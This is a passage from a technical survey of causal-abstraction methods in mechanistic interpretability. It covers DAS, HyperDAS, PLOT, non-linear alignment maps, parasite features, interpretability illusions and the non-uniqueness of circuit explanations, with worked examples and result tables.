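The reflection in the third step is a Householder transformation. The second network computes a vector w from the encoding and multiplies the shared directions by I − 2wwᵀ/(wᵀw). This flips each direction's component along w and leaves the rest unchanged, so the directions stay at right angles to one another. During training, HyperDAS can blend several tokens, because gradient descent cannot work with all-or-nothing choices. A penalty discourages pairing one source token with many base tokens, and in the final test each token can have at most one partner.

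Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS with Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute, and the isolation score is the share that leave a different attribute unchanged. For example, swapping the latitude of Vienna for that of Paris should not change the answer about Vienna's country. The table averages each score over the five kinds of entity. The baseline is a version of DAS that trains on several attributes at once and always intervenes at the last token of the name. The last column is the mean of the two scores. The paper reports slightly different overall figures for two rows, 76.0 for the baseline and 80.7 for the single HyperDAS trained on all five kinds of entity.

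| Method | Cause | Isolation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS baseline | 64.4 | 87.4 | 75.9 |
| HyperDAS, one per kind of entity | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for all kinds | 72.4 | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| HyperDAS with symmetric positions, one per kind | 64.1 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS with symmetric positions, one for all kinds | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

HyperDAS improves on the baseline but takes about 2.4 times as much computation on a single attribute. Most of the gain disappears in the symmetric version, which must choose tokens the same way in the base and the source. Sun and colleagues built this version because a concept should be read from and written to the same place if that place really stores it. For three-token city names, the unrestricted version usually read from the last token and wrote to the second-last. This may change the answer effectively, but it shows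 less clearly where the model stores the attribute. The symmetric version for all kinds of entity hardly found anything, as its score was close to the roughly 50 that doing nothing would get.

The second network can also learn a shortcut. If a prompt asks for a country and the description says "latitude", the correct result is no change, so a network that has access to both could turn off the swap without separating latitude from country. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base prompt that names the attribute. They also warn that powerful methods of this kind may steer a model instead of interpreting it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) traces much of the unusually strong effect of some DAS subspaces to the training objective.

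HyperDAS requires the researcher to choose the layer. Chang and colleagues developed PLOT to narrow that choice. They record how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level model's output, and how swapping each layer's activations changes the network's output. They then match variables to layers with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for pairing two collections so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. DAS then runs only at the selected layers. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, running DAS at all 26 layers took 510 minutes and gave an average IIA of 0.896, while running it with PLOT took 25 minutes and gave 0.875.

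The next table shows what each method automates.

| Method | Layer | Token position | Subspace | Size of subspace | Variables, their values and the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | tried one by one | chosen by hand | learned | tried one by one | supplied |
| Boundless DAS | tried one by one | tried one by one | learned | learned | supplied |
| HyperDAS | tried one by one | learned | learned for each description | set by hand (128 of 4,096) | supplied |
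| PLOT with DAS | selected by matching effects | chosen by hand (last token) | learned | tried one by one | supplied |

### How far this is discovery

DAS can find things that researchers did not expect. Boundless DAS found that Alpaca's price checks appear just after the price and need very few dimensions, neither of which researchers had specified in advance. In the deep layers of Llama3-8B, HyperDAS often intervened at the punctuation in JSON-formatted prompts, where nobody had previously found attributes.

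However, the loss determines which variables DAS finds, and the loss is computed from the supplied model. In the two-unit example, the coordinates at 10° contain exactly the same information as those at 45°. The 45° axes stand out only because a swap there changes L and leaves R alone, and training can favor them only if the high-level model predicts what such a swap should do. Without those predictions, gradient descent has no loss to minimize. Geiger and colleagues say that using DAS requires at least a partial causal graph and pairs of inputs that differ in the values of its variables.

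A researcher can run DAS for several high-level models and compare their scores, as in all three comparisons above, but can only choose among the models supplied. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they are limited by "the space of causal models we think to test ourselves". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same distinction, contrasting DAS, which looks for an alignment to one high-level model, with work on discovering abstractions.

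Still, a well-placed subspace can help researchers find a better hypothesis. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in a circle, so a natural guess was that the model adds months by moving around the circle. The study used DAS with three supplied variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. The two inputs were easy to swap just before one component of layer 18 and much harder to swap just after it, where the result became available. Separate DAS runs on weekdays, hours and ordinary addition gave nearly the same pattern.

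That similarity suggested a hypothesis that was not in the supplied model: Llama first does ordinary addition and only later converts the sum to a month. To test it, the researchers copied activations between tasks, within the subspaces that DAS had learned for the tasks' outputs. When they copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it answered 14. Sums of 3 and 15 also stayed distinct, although both correspond to March. The copied sum appeared in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100.

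DAS had trained one of those subspaces to carry the resulting month, but around layer 18 that subspace carried a number that Llama had not yet converted to a month. As with the word relations in BERT, the supplied variable led DAS to the right place but described its contents wrongly. The researchers corrected the description themselves, after noticing that four tasks looked alike and working out which swap would distinguish a month from a sum.

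## When a learned alignment confirms a variable the network does not use

In BERT and Llama, DAS found subspaces that the networks used, and only the labels were wrong. An alignment search with enough freedom to choose its coordinates can fail more seriously, because it can make swaps have the predicted effect for a variable that the network does not use.

One example small enough to check by hand is the model from Geiger, Harding and Icard that contains L but never uses it, treated as a network with two units. The first unit, d₁, records L. The second, d₂, holds the final answer, and the output copies d₂.

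Now re-express the two units as

y₁ = d₁

y₂ = 1 if d₁ = d₂, otherwise 0

This loses no information, since y₁ and y₂ together determine d₂. y₂ always equals R, because the answer is 1 exactly when L and R agree, so comparing the answer with L gives back R. The base input (a,a,b,c) has d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, so (y₁, y₂) = (1, 0). The source input (d,e,f,f) has d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0, so (y₁, y₂) = (0, 1). Copying y₁ from source to base gives (0, 0). When y₂ is 0, d₂ differs from d₁, so translating back gives d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. The network outputs 1, as algorithm A predicts.

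This happens for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% even though d₁ has no connection to the output. The output changed because translating back into the original units rewrote d₂.

No linear map could do this. Changing L from 1 to 0 has to raise d₂ from 0 to 1 for the base (a,a,b,c), but lower it from 1 to 0 for the base (a,a,b,b). But if the source differs from the base only in d₁, a swap under a linear map shifts d₂ by the same amount in both cases.

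### Any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that the example is no accident. If the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
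- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

"Abstraction" here covers only swaps of values that actual inputs produce.

For one layer and one variable V, the proof builds the map in stages. The first stage maps the activations to new coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own. For instance, if the inputs are numbered, the activations for input 17 could become (17, 17, …, 17). This is possible because no two inputs have the same activations. The first coordinate then represents V.

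Next, suppose we swap that coordinate from source 42 into base 17. No input produces the result, (42, 17, …, 17), so we can still choose how the map treats it. The result identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm predicts. The map therefore translates it back into unused activations for which the network gives exactly that output. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Slightly different activations give the same output, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and the map can use new ones each time and remain invertible. The construction then moves on to the next layer. If source and base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the proof relies on the network's own output being correct.

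Such a map is a lookup table with an entry for each ordered pair of different inputs. With objects numbered 1 to 6, the equality task has 1,296 inputs, so the table needs 1,678,320 entries. The table already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only supplies activations that lead to "true" and activations that lead to "false".

The second condition rules out some high-level models, as the hand-built equality network shows. Its first layer has the activations (0, 0, 0, 1) for both (1,1,2,3) and (4,4,2,3). With (1,1,2,3) as base and (4,4,2,3) as source, a high-level model that stores the identity of the first object predicts that the swap will change the output from 0 to 1, since neither pair would then match. But the activations to be exchanged are identical, so the swap does nothing under any alignment map. We can therefore reject this high-level model for that layer outright,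 which is rarely possible.

Trained networks seldom discard information so completely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights give different inputs different activations with probability one. A check of 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained equality network, repeated with ten random seeds, found no two with the same activations. The third condition is less certain to hold, because some language models can never rank certain tokens first, though this appears to be rare.

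### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. The same paper therefore compares three kinds of map on the equality task: one that leaves the neurons as they are, the linear map used in DAS, and a non-linear map. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a small neural network designed to be easy to run backwards.

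With linear maps, the results resembled those of the original DAS study. IIA for the two equalities was high in the early layers and fell sharply in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The linear results had seemed to show where the network represents the two comparisons, but with the more flexible map, IIA no longer distinguished between the layers.

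A RevNet also aligned the two equalities with the first layer of an untrained network. The best of five runs scored above 80% on input pairs the map had not seen. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

Even the RevNet could not align the model that stores the first object. Its IIA stayed around 50%, and when trained on 1,280,000 examples it never exceeded 55% on those same examples. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on the training set, which is what we would expect from a lookup table with limited room. The trained network only barely separates different first objects. In its first layer, inputs with the same two equality values could be as little as 0.0006 apart, while inputs with different values stayed at least about 0.01 apart. So the theorem holds for this model too, but the map is hard to find.

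The second task was indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave something to". A competent model completes it with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If we swap in the value from a sentence with the other order, the model should name the other person.

The experiments used four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but a RevNet reached perfect IIA on untrained versions of all four. It also found alignments in the two small models after full training, but with lower IIA than before, possibly because their activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

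A network can pass a test of how it solves a task even if it cannot solve the task. Every scored run contains a swap, and after a swap the map can send the network any activations. The map can therefore learn the task itself and use the rest of the network to output the answer. When the map was trained on the smallest untrained model, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then fell abruptly, as if the map had just learned the rule.

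The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one, while RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This is some evidence for using linear maps, but it isn't decisive. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

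### Control and explanation

One could object that these maps overfit. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists for a known set of inputs, not that it can be learned from a sample or will work on new inputs. A further experiment supports this objection. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, no map worked on the untrained model, so the earlier success there had depended on having seen the names. On the fully trained model, a RevNet was still perfect and a linear map did reasonably well.

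But overfitting does not fully explain the high scores. In the equality experiment, each input was a fresh random vector, and the map for the untrained network still scored above 80% on new inputs. Testing on new examples of the same kind is evidently too weak a check, at least when a task is simple enough for the map to learn.

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem. It strengthens an old argument, which the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made famous, that without limits on the mapping almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the definition, although most people take such a conclusion as proof that it is too loose. They keep it because even a contrived alignment gives an experimenter control over the network. Every intervention on the high-level model has a matching operation on the network with the predicted effect, and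 the experimenter can change one variable while leaving the others alone. They think this is enough if we only want to know what would happen to one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs.

They say we almost never want only that. Researchers see a small sample of a network's behaviour and hope to predict the rest, including what the network will do after further training. Tasks are also open-ended. A child who can compare two faces should be able to compare two arrows, but a lookup table for faces has no entry for arrows. On this view the network does implement the algorithm, but saying so explains little unless the alignment uses parts that are native to how the network works.

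This division is reasonable, but Geiger, Harding and Icard do not say which maps count as native, and they expect the answer to vary between kinds of system and task. They are also somewhat reassured by how hard the contrived maps were to learn. The maps were hard to learn for the model that stores the first object, but much less so for indirect object identification, where a RevNet succeeded on four untrained language models.

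One argument for allowing only linear maps is that later layers can easily read information that a linear map can extract. But linear maps may be unable to isolate some variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both positions share one line, so no linear subspace isolates either of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named for the choice between linear maps, which may miss variables the network uses, and unrestricted maps, which can find variables that aren't there. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy, and never settled it. The paper recommends deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect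 linear encoding.

### Joining two unrelated directions

Linear maps have a milder version of the same problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that steers the output. Swapping between the groups then changes the output, so the network appears to have a variable that connects the groups to the output. They call this a parasite feature.

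In "The man next to the counter is…", the verb is singular because the subject is singular. The main example tests a false rule, that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb, so that men take "is" and women take "are". A language model that knows English does not follow this rule, so the test should reject it.

Suppose we add one neuron, g, to such a model, and g is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, so that the model predicts "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For example, (g, n) could be (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". Both take "is" because n is negative.

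Next, DAS swaps along an axis halfway between g and n. Swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence adds 1 to both g and n, which moves the sentence to (0, 0.5) and changes the verb to "are". The reverse swap moves the woman's sentence to (0, −1.5), and the verb stays "is". Both results agree with the invented rule, even though the neuron that supplied the gender still has no influence on anything.

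A rotation can do this only within limits. When the two directions are at right angles, swapping along a rotated axis shifts n by at most half the difference in g, and the 45-degree axis gives the largest shift. If n were −3 instead of −0.5, the swap would raise it only to −2 and the verb would stay singular.

A linear map that can also stretch has no such limit. Consider the coordinates

y₁ = g

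y₂ = n − 2g

With n = −3, the man's sentence has y₁ = −1 and y₂ = −1. Replacing y₁ with the woman's value of 1 and translating back gives g = 1 and n = −1 + 2 = 1, so the verb becomes "are". The reverse swap gives n = −7 and "is". The factor 2 in the formula determines the size of the shift.

The paper's theorem gives conditions under which a suitable factor exists. Some direction must separate the two groups, and some direction must steer the output. The factor must be large enough that a swap between groups always moves the state past the point where the output changes, and small enough that a swap within a group never does. Suppose g varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men, and n is always −3. Two sentences of different gender then differ in g by at least 1.8, and two of the same gender by at most 0.2, so any factor between 1.67 and 15 works. In general,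 the groups must be compact and far apart compared with the distance to the boundary between outputs. The conditions do not require the network to connect the two directions.

Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for pure rotations, under stricter conditions. A search restricted to rotations is therefore safer, but it can still find a parasite feature.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

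Makelov, Lange and colleagues described a predecessor of this idea, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). A network with three hidden units can produce one. In their example, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network outputs x, all of which comes from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is zero for every input.

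With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the axis halfway between the first two units adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced x with 5. A researcher would conclude that this axis carries x, even though the swap didn't change the third unit, which carries x to the output when the network runs normally.

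Makelov and colleagues called such a result unfaithful because it depends on the null space of the later layers, the directions in which a change has no effect on what follows. Wu, Geiger (an author of both papers) and colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, also in 2024. Earlier layers have no reason to write a variable in exactly the direction that later layers read, so even a genuine variable may lie partly in the null space. A swap that uses the null space is not suspect for that reason alone. In their view, the supposed illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and whether they count as illusions depends on what one means by a cause.

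The reply seems right about null spaces, but it is a weaker defense of parasite features. A real language model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", though not between "is" and "are", so gender need not lie in a null space. Plural subjects regularly activate the direction for verb number, so that direction need not be dormant either. A swap may even produce activations that are normal for the model but not for that sentence, so a check for unusual activations could miss it. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusions as a special case and attribute the fault instead to joining two causally unrelated directions.

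The difficulty then lies in the word "unrelated", which they admit is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two signs that should usually be enough to show that two concepts are unrelated. The concepts may be unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English, or moving the state along the first direction may not shift the boundary between outputs. Concepts can be unrelated without showing either sign, and the first sign doesn't help when the proposed variable is plausible.

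### A carry that addition does not need

The carry in two-digit addition is a plausible example of a variable the network does not use. If the network did use it, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the one from 18 + 11 = 29, which is zero, should change the answer to 81. DAS had trouble finding the carry in Llama-3.1-8B in the *MIB* benchmark, even though the model gets over 99% of these sums right.

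Sutter and colleagues gave the search a little more freedom. Their map first rotates the whole activation vector, as DAS does, and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. Swaps replace one of the two. This much freedom was enough in the gender example, because g and n span a plane. With this map, the swaps changed Llama's answers as the carry algorithm predicts.

That result alone could have been good news, since a rotation may be unable to isolate the carry. To find out, Sutter and colleagues set the state to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. They did the same for a variable they had good reason to trust, the grammatical number of the subject in Pythia-1B. Singular sentences lay in the region where that model produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region where it produces plural verbs, so a single direction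 both separated the inputs and changed the output. Sums with and without a carry were instead separated along one diagonal, in a region where the answer did not change, while the answer went up or down by 10 along the other diagonal. The plane for gender and verb number had the same layout as the one for the carry.

They then removed the plane from Llama's activations at layer 20, where the swaps had worked best, and had the model do addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. With random digits, 45% of sums have a carry, so a model that depended on this plane for carrying should have made far more mistakes.

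The drop of 0.3 percentage points is a little larger than the variation among random planes (standard deviation 0.13 points), so the model may make some use of the plane. Language models can also compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the plane therefore gives strong evidence that it is unnecessary, but does not prove that it is unused.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers kept the carry as the variable but changed its supposed effect. Instead of adding or subtracting 10, a swap should now add or subtract n, a number from 1 to 9. With n = 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the search found an alignment for every n, and at least 96.6% of the swaps gave the predicted answer. An equally good result for 10 is therefore no evidence about whether Llama carries. The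 model could still encode the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

In a last example, Llama judged whether sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" had positive or negative sentiment. The map learned to control the judgement through the noun, with entertainment nouns standing for positive and food nouns for negative. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, swapping between the two kinds of noun raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of about 37.

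That last detail weakens the reply that testing generalisation can expose a spurious alignment. Using different names for training and testing exposed the alignment with an untrained Pythia model, because the map had memorised names. A parasite feature does not depend on memorisation. Llama distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction that controls its verdict, so both parts of the feature carry over to new words, even though the connection between them comes only from the map.

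The table sets out which results hold for which maps.

| Alignment map | What the theorems establish | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, as in DAS | parasite features can arise, under strict conditions | some effect of gender on verb number, no reliable alignment for the carry |
| Invertible linear map | parasite features can arise, under looser conditions | strong effects for verb number, the carry and sentiment, with extra freedom in only two coordinates |
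| Any invertible function | every algorithm fits every network that meets the five conditions | RevNets reached perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models and over 80% on an untrained equality network |

### What a search for high IIA rewards

When a researcher tests one well-motivated hypothesis, a constructed variable is a false positive. A discovery program that tries many hypotheses and keeps the ones with the highest IIA will collect such false positives systematically. Among the variants of the carry, it would find high scores for carries worth 3, 7 and 10, and IIA would provide little basis for choosing the last. A more flexible map would raise the scores without bringing the program any closer to the method the network uses. Some of the high-scoring descriptions are wrong, which makes this a different problem from having several algorithms that accurately describe one network at different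 levels of detail.

Researchers often compare a learned subspace with a random one, as in the Alpaca study, but this baseline offers little protection against false confirmation because a random subspace involves no training that could construct the variable. A fairer comparison trains the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network, or on a variable that nobody believes the network uses, such as a carry worth 3. If those alignments score as well as the real one, IIA does not distinguish between them. Removing the subspace provides a check that does not depend on IIA, though the result is of little use if the network can compensate for the removal. Comparisons with trained controls are even more necessary for the non-linear extension of DAS in the BlackboxNLP competition than for DAS itself.

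A program could run most of these checks automatically, but it would have more trouble choosing the absurd variable. Sutter and colleagues could recognise their first parasite feature because they knew that English verbs do not agree with gender, and a carry worth 3 because they knew how to add. When nobody knows a system's method, as with a protein-folding network, a researcher may not be able to tell absurd candidates from surprising ones.

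## Searching over candidate models

Alignment searches and trained controls both take the high-level model as given, so neither helps a researcher whose model has failed. Researchers have tried to automate the choice of model in two ways. One is to list and test every model in some class. The other is to start with one imperfect model and use its failed swaps to work out what it lacks.

### Testing every model in a class

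In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of what a network does. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the evidence and assumptions single it out, up to harmless relabelling. The researchers trained networks so small that a computer could go through all the candidate explanations, each consisting of an algorithm made of logic gates and the places in the network that hold the gates' values.

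Researchers can look for these two parts in either order. A circuit-first search starts with the place, by looking for a circuit, which is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that got every answer right. They then went through each of these layer by layer and recorded every logic gate that a neuron could stand for, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding into it.

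An algorithm-first search works like the tests in earlier sections. It lists formulas for the function, tries every way of assigning each formula's intermediate gates to neurons, and keeps the assignments with an IIA of 100%.

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs A and B is true. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas. Both reached an IIA of 100%, and they fitted the network in 159 ways in total.

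For another network of the same size, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR that use "and", "or" and "not" with at most three levels of gates, and four passed.

| Formula for XOR | Ways to place it in the network |
|---|---|
| (A or B) and not (A and B) | 2 |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B)] | 2 |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B)] and (A or B) | 4 |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B) or not (A or B)] | 4 |

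All four formulas describe a single method, with or without an extra check. The top two each have one variable for whether at least one input is true and another for whether both are, and these variables sit in the same neurons. These two formulas differ only in which value of each variable is labeled "true". The bottom two are related in the same way, and both include a redundant second check that at least one input is true. The method's location is still ambiguous, since even the simplest formula fits in two places.

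The circuit-first counts include both real and avoidable ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations for one circuit in this network. In half of them, one first-layer neuron represents whether both inputs are true and its neighbour represents whether either is. In the other half, the roles are reversed. This can happen when a neuron's activation has three levels, for no, one or two true inputs, because whoever interprets the neuron must choose a threshold between "false" and "true". A threshold between the lower two levels makes the neuron an "or" gate, and one between the upper two makes it an "and" gate.

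Other interpretations differ only in states that no input produces. Call the two neurons before the output u and v, where u is 1 if A equals B, and v is 1 unless both inputs are true. One interpretation on the list computes the output as "not u" and another as "v and not u". They differ only when u and v are both 0, which no input can produce because u = 0 requires exactly one true input and v = 0 requires two. An interchange intervention can create this state. The base (true, true) gives u = 1 and v = 0, and copying u from the source (true, false) makes both 0. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0, so this intervention would eliminate one of them. Both stayed on the list because the circuit-first criteria involve no such interventions.

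The algorithm-first search does use swaps, and it consistently found fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true circuit-first numbers are higher, because the researchers tried only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

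Changing the training changed the number of explanations but did not reduce it to one. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline stopped at four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The noise did not significantly change the results of the algorithm-first search. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

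Ambiguity also appeared in a larger network trained on richer data. The researchers trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) examines the same question in language models and defines a strong form of non-uniqueness, in which two circuits both preserve the model's performance but share few connections.

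Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they leave open whether one is necessary. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to support prediction and control, several can work equally well. A safety auditor may not accept several explanations as equally good. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from non-uniqueness, but considers the case where someone has to file an explanation with a regulator, and measures how much circuit evidence changes across seven defensible choices of analysis.

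### How the number of candidates grows

The XOR network has 18 connections. Keeping or deleting each one gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible selections. With five neurons per hidden layer instead of three, there are 40 connections and more than a trillion selections. The number of possible variables grows even faster. A yes-or-no variable that depends on n yes-or-no inputs can be any of 2^(2ⁿ) functions, which is 16 for two inputs, 65,536 for four, and about 18 quintillion for six.

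The list of algorithms that solve a task is also infinite, because one can always add useless steps, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The redundant check in the table is such a step. An exhaustive search therefore needs a cut-off, such as three levels of gates. For complex tasks, it can be hard to propose even one candidate. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this step "highly ad hoc" and say it is often unclear how to formulate a plausible algorithm.

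A longer list also contains more wrong models that fit by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. This correction is not enough when several explanations really do fit equally well. In that case, the 2025 paper argues, the probability of settling on a false one grows with the size and complexity of the hypothesis space, the set of models a search can return.

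### Choosing among the survivors

Preferring simpler candidates breaks some ties. In the XOR table, it rules out the two formulas with a redundant check. It cannot decide between two locations of the same size, and Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity or sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

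Preferring simpler models can even lead to the wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers an output that is on whenever component A or component B is on. If both are normally on together, a circuit with only A or only B reproduces the output and is simpler than the true circuit, which contains both. Only the true circuit correctly predicts the output when either component is switched off alone. With A off, the A-only circuit predicts that the output goes off, but B keeps it on, and the B-only circuit fails in the same way with B off.

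Restricting the class of models helps when many models fit because the evidence reveals little about mechanisms. But if they fit because the network has several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce its behavior, more targeted interventions are needed.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn targeted intervention into a procedure:

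1. Keep every candidate that fits the observed data.
2. Find an intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different results.
3. Perform it on the network, and discard the candidates that got it wrong.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

Several models may remain at the end, but they all make the same predictions about every permitted intervention, so the choice among them doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those interventions. If the true model was on the original list, the remaining models' predictions also match the network's behavior under those interventions.

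The experiments use images of three coloured digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the left of the other two digits; otherwise it selects the right. The network must output whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But after an edit to a single digit, their answers differed from the shape-based one 26% of the time.

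The procedure was tested on 18 networks built so that a single known unit holds the network's representation of each digit, so there was no need to search for an alignment. When only modest edits to the images were permitted, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Whenever the network's true high-level model was among the candidates, the guarantee held for every permitted intervention.

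When the true model is missing from the candidates, the procedure can fail without warning. Three of the networks had a separate route around a unit that all the candidates relied on. Once the procedure could intervene on that unit and make larger edits, 97% of runs on these networks ended with a false guarantee. The procedure tests only interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, and all the candidates wrongly predicted that changing the unit would matter. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees. A search that picks its own experiments therefore also needs some chosen independently of its candidates.

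The search can also require too much computation. The number of candidate models doubles with each yes-or-no entry that the data don't determine. Even deciding whether a feasible intervention can distinguish two candidates is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Sun and Toneva avoid the list of candidate models by asking the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that play no role in the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, there should be no consistent difference between these similarities.

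One test of the method used hand-coded transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, with 100 implementations of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The method could let researchers explain an algorithm once instead of explaining it again for each network that uses it.

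### Revising a model from its failures

A causal model that fails on some inputs may help researchers find a better one. Li and colleagues do this in four steps, which they illustrate with the GPT-2 model that computes "(p and q) or r". Each input is a sequence of six tokens. p is true when the tokens in one pair differ, q when those in a second pair differ, and r when those in a third pair match.

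1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its own mistakes don't count against the high-level model. GPT-2 got 99.7% right.
2. Find an alignment. The researchers deliberately began with a high-level model whose only variable is the final answer, and DAS found the early location with an IIA of about 0.78.
3. Group inputs that are interchangeable. Two inputs count as interchangeable if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. A computer looks for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are interchangeable, sets it aside, and may then look for another. The remaining inputs form a last group.
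4. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input. This checks whether the grouping holds beyond the original sample and helps to identify what separates the groups.

The grouping step relaxes an idea from the MQNLI study, which looked for a set of inputs in which every swap works. One failure rules out such a set, so the grouping step uses a 98% threshold instead. Finding the largest group is too slow in general, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and adds others one at a time.

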